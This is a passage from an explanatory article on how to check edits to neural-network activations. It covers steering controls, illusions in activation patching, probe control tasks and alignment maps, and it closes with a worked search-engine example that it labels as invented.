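Simai and colleagues also used their decoder to steer a language model, replacing its activations with decoded versions labeled non-toxic. They ran a control that many studies omit, in which they encoded and decoded the activations without changing the label. With a smaller code, both procedures made the text unusable, so the cause was reconstruction error. With a larger code, steering lowered the toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.050, while the control lowered it only to 0.145, so most of the reduction came from changing the label.

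Simai and colleagues also tested an edit by inverting it, which is possible for many fixed operations. Anyone who knows the edit can undo a sign flip, offset or rotation, so these operations can't remove information. One invertible affine edit lowered a fresh probe's accuracy at detecting toxicity from 86.8 to 71.3 percent, and inverting the edit brought accuracy back to 84.9 percent.

### The right output through an unused pathway

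Activation patching runs a network on one input while replacing part of an activation h with the value it has for another input, h′. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches along a single direction v of length 1:

h becomes h + (v · h′ − v · h)v

Even if the output changes to match the second input, the network may not store the relevant property along v. For example, in one network with three hidden units, an input x produces the activation (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is 0 for every input.

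Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 3 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activation from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3) and the output from 3 to 5. This is the correct output for an input of 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit, the only one that normally carries the input to the output. The patch picked up the difference between the inputs from the first unit and affected the output through the second.

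Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave some milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". They fitted a direction in one layer so that patching along it would make the model favor the wrong name. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent on average, but replacing the layer's entire activation increased that preference by 8 percent. They then removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. This should have made little difference if the rest normally carried the information, but the effect fell to 13.5 percent. A direction fitted in the residual stream passed the same test, with its effect falling only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent.

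Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The three-unit network partly supports the objection, because rotating its coordinates makes the suspicious direction the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

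Someone who only wants to change the output doesn't need to settle this dispute. But a patch that activates a normally constant unit puts the network in a state that ordinary inputs don't produce, so success on one set of prompts is weaker evidence that the patch will work on others.

### Steering toward a letter or a meaning

Many tests of steering use multiple-choice questions. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the vectors in these tests steer toward an answer's meaning or its letter. They used questions about whether a behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation, such as a ship's engineer cooking the food. They computed mean-difference vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters while keeping the vectors fixed.

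The table shows how much steering raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to the answer it was meant to replace, averaged over four language models. The middle column identifies the answers by the letters they had when the vector was computed, and the last column identifies them by meaning.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift by original letter | Shift by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
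| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

All these numbers are after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. The vector seems to work very well with the original letters, but under every other assignment its effect followed the letters more than the meanings. The largest shift by meaning, 2.18, occurred when "taboo" kept its letter, so the letters may have caused part of it.

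Gao and colleagues then found the activation directions to which the letter scores were most sensitive. The part of the steering vector along these directions made up 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3 percent of the shift by letter, while the rest produced 1.0 percent. Computing the vector before the answer options appeared almost eliminated the shift by letter, but the resulting vector wasn't useful for the meaning either.

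The result isn't universal. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, followed the meaning more in a test that also varied the symbols and the order of the options. On a dataset of actions labeled bad, ok or good, the models also followed the meaning more on average. Multiple-choice results can mislead in other ways. A published vector for refusal raised refusal scores on multiple-choice questions without increasing refusals in open-ended answers, while one for sycophancy worked only on open-ended answers. The same checks would be useful for Curveball steering, whose advantage over the mean difference was mainly on multiple-choice questions.

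### When the map does the computation

A learned map can be flexible enough to compute a property that the network itself does not compute. For example, if an activation contains two bits, a nonlinear probe may predict with perfect accuracy whether they differ, even if the network never compares them.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, called a control task. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and found that popular probes of the encoder ELMo had low selectivity. Probes on ELMo's first layer predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, but had much lower selectivity.

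Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 that anyone measuring how much information an embedding contains should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. This is reasonable for a privacy audit, because an attacker can use any probe. It is less helpful for deciding whether a network represents a property in a form that its later layers can use.

Researchers sometimes claim that a network implements an algorithm because a map aligns the algorithm's variables with the network's activations. To test the alignment, they change a variable, use the map to make the corresponding change in the activations, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues, including Pimentel, proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can align any algorithm with any network. If the activations still distinguish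 every input, the map can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and produce activations that lead to the required output. In an experiment with the same kind of name-prediction task, their maps achieved perfect alignment with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that alignment means little without an assumption about how networks encode information. Linearity is one such assumption, but they do not conclude that researchers should use only linear maps. Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argued in the same year that questions about what a system computes are best studied together with generalization and prediction. A map that has only memorized its training cases should fail on sufficiently different ones, but a map that has learned the algorithm may still succeed.

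A search engine can use a map that does all the computation itself, as long as the map works on new queries. A claim about a network's internal state needs more evidence, such as results from fitting the same map to an untrained network. For the simulated worlds, a network that drew the next frame directly from the state did about as well as the inverse map, so the map's success may depend little on the network being edited.

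### A procedure for checking an edit

These steps apply to fixed operations and learned maps alike:

1. State what the edit should change, what it should leave alone and which downstream reader will use the result.
2. Hold out whole kinds of input, such as topics, words or cell types. A random split can put the same words on both sides and hide lexical memorization.
3. Score the unedited embedding, which is the baseline missing from the study of negated Reddit posts. Also score one constant vector for all inputs, the target of the nearest training example, and a random edit of equal size.
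4. Give the edited embeddings to the actual reader. Measure target change and collateral change separately, as the two scores for simulated worlds do.
5. Keep the edit fixed and vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the letters of the answers.
6. If the aim is to remove a property, train new linear and nonlinear readers to recover it, and test them within groups that share the task label.
7. Repeat the test whenever the encoder or the reader changes, including when someone retrains the reader.

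The random edit in step 3 shows how much damage any edit would cause. When Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so using that method alone would have made parts of speech seem much more important to the model. But random directions usually account for less of an activation's length than the part-of-speech directions do, so a random edit that moves the activation equally far is a stricter control than one that removes the same number of directions.

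### An invented example: removing a topic from a search

This example uses an invented newspaper archive and invented numbers. The archive's search engine ranks articles by their cosine similarity to the query and lets users exclude a topic. For example, someone might search for "coffee harvest in Brazil" and exclude finance. To exclude the topic, the engine subtracts a multiple of a topic vector t from the query's embedding q. For finance, t is the average embedding of finance articles minus the average embedding of all articles.

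The developers want to know whether this works, and whether a learned affine map would work better:

f(q, t) = Aq + Bt + b

Editors choose the articles they would want for each of 5,000 combinations of a query and one of 40 unwanted topics. The average embedding of the articles chosen for a combination is its target vector. The developers fit the map to these targets, with a penalty for departing from plain subtraction. They use the same combinations to choose how much of t to subtract.

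They then test everything on 300 new queries and 10 new topics. Editors read the first ten results for each query and count how many are about the unwanted topic and how many match the rest of the query. A useful result matches the rest of the query and isn't about the unwanted topic.

| Vector given to the search index | About the unwanted topic | Match the rest of the query | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
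| Unedited query | 4.1 | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| Same vector for every query | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Target of the nearest training query | 1.9 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Query plus a random vector | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Query minus the topic | 1.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Learned affine map | 1.5 | 6.9 | 5.8 |

Subtraction removes about two thirds of the unwanted results, so it would look successful if the developers measured only that. But it also loses so many relevant articles that users get slightly fewer useful results than with no edit. The constant vector is best at avoiding the unwanted topic because it returns the same few articles for every query. The random vector is as long as the larger of the two edits, but it does little damage because a random direction is nearly at right angles to every article's embedding. The losses from subtraction therefore come mainly from its direction rather than its size.

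The learned map is the only edit that beats the unedited query. It also beats the nearest training query, so it does more than look up a similar case. On new queries about the 40 familiar topics, it returns 6.9 useful results instead of 5.8. The 40 topic vectors span at most 40 of the embedding's 768 dimensions, and the training data determine B only within that span. Outside it, the penalty reduces the map to subtraction. Training on more topics could fix this, but adding queries about the same 40 wouldn't.

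The developers next check for unintended changes among articles unrelated to finance. Most finance articles in the archive are about New York, so the topic vector for finance also points toward New York. Subtracting this vector reduces New York's share of the non-finance results from 20 to 9 percent. As with the chest tubes, the edit has removed something associated with the unwanted property. The developers could reduce this effect by computing the difference between finance articles and other articles separately for each city, then averaging the differences.

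A few months after the developers adopt the learned map, the search engine begins to display "No good matches" when the best article has a cosine below 0.5 with the query. The map's outputs resemble averages of article embeddings, so they have higher cosines with articles than short queries do. As a result, the message almost never appears after an edit, even when the archive has nothing suitable. The ranking is the same as before, so the original test could not have found this problem, and the developers have to repeat the test with the new rule in place.
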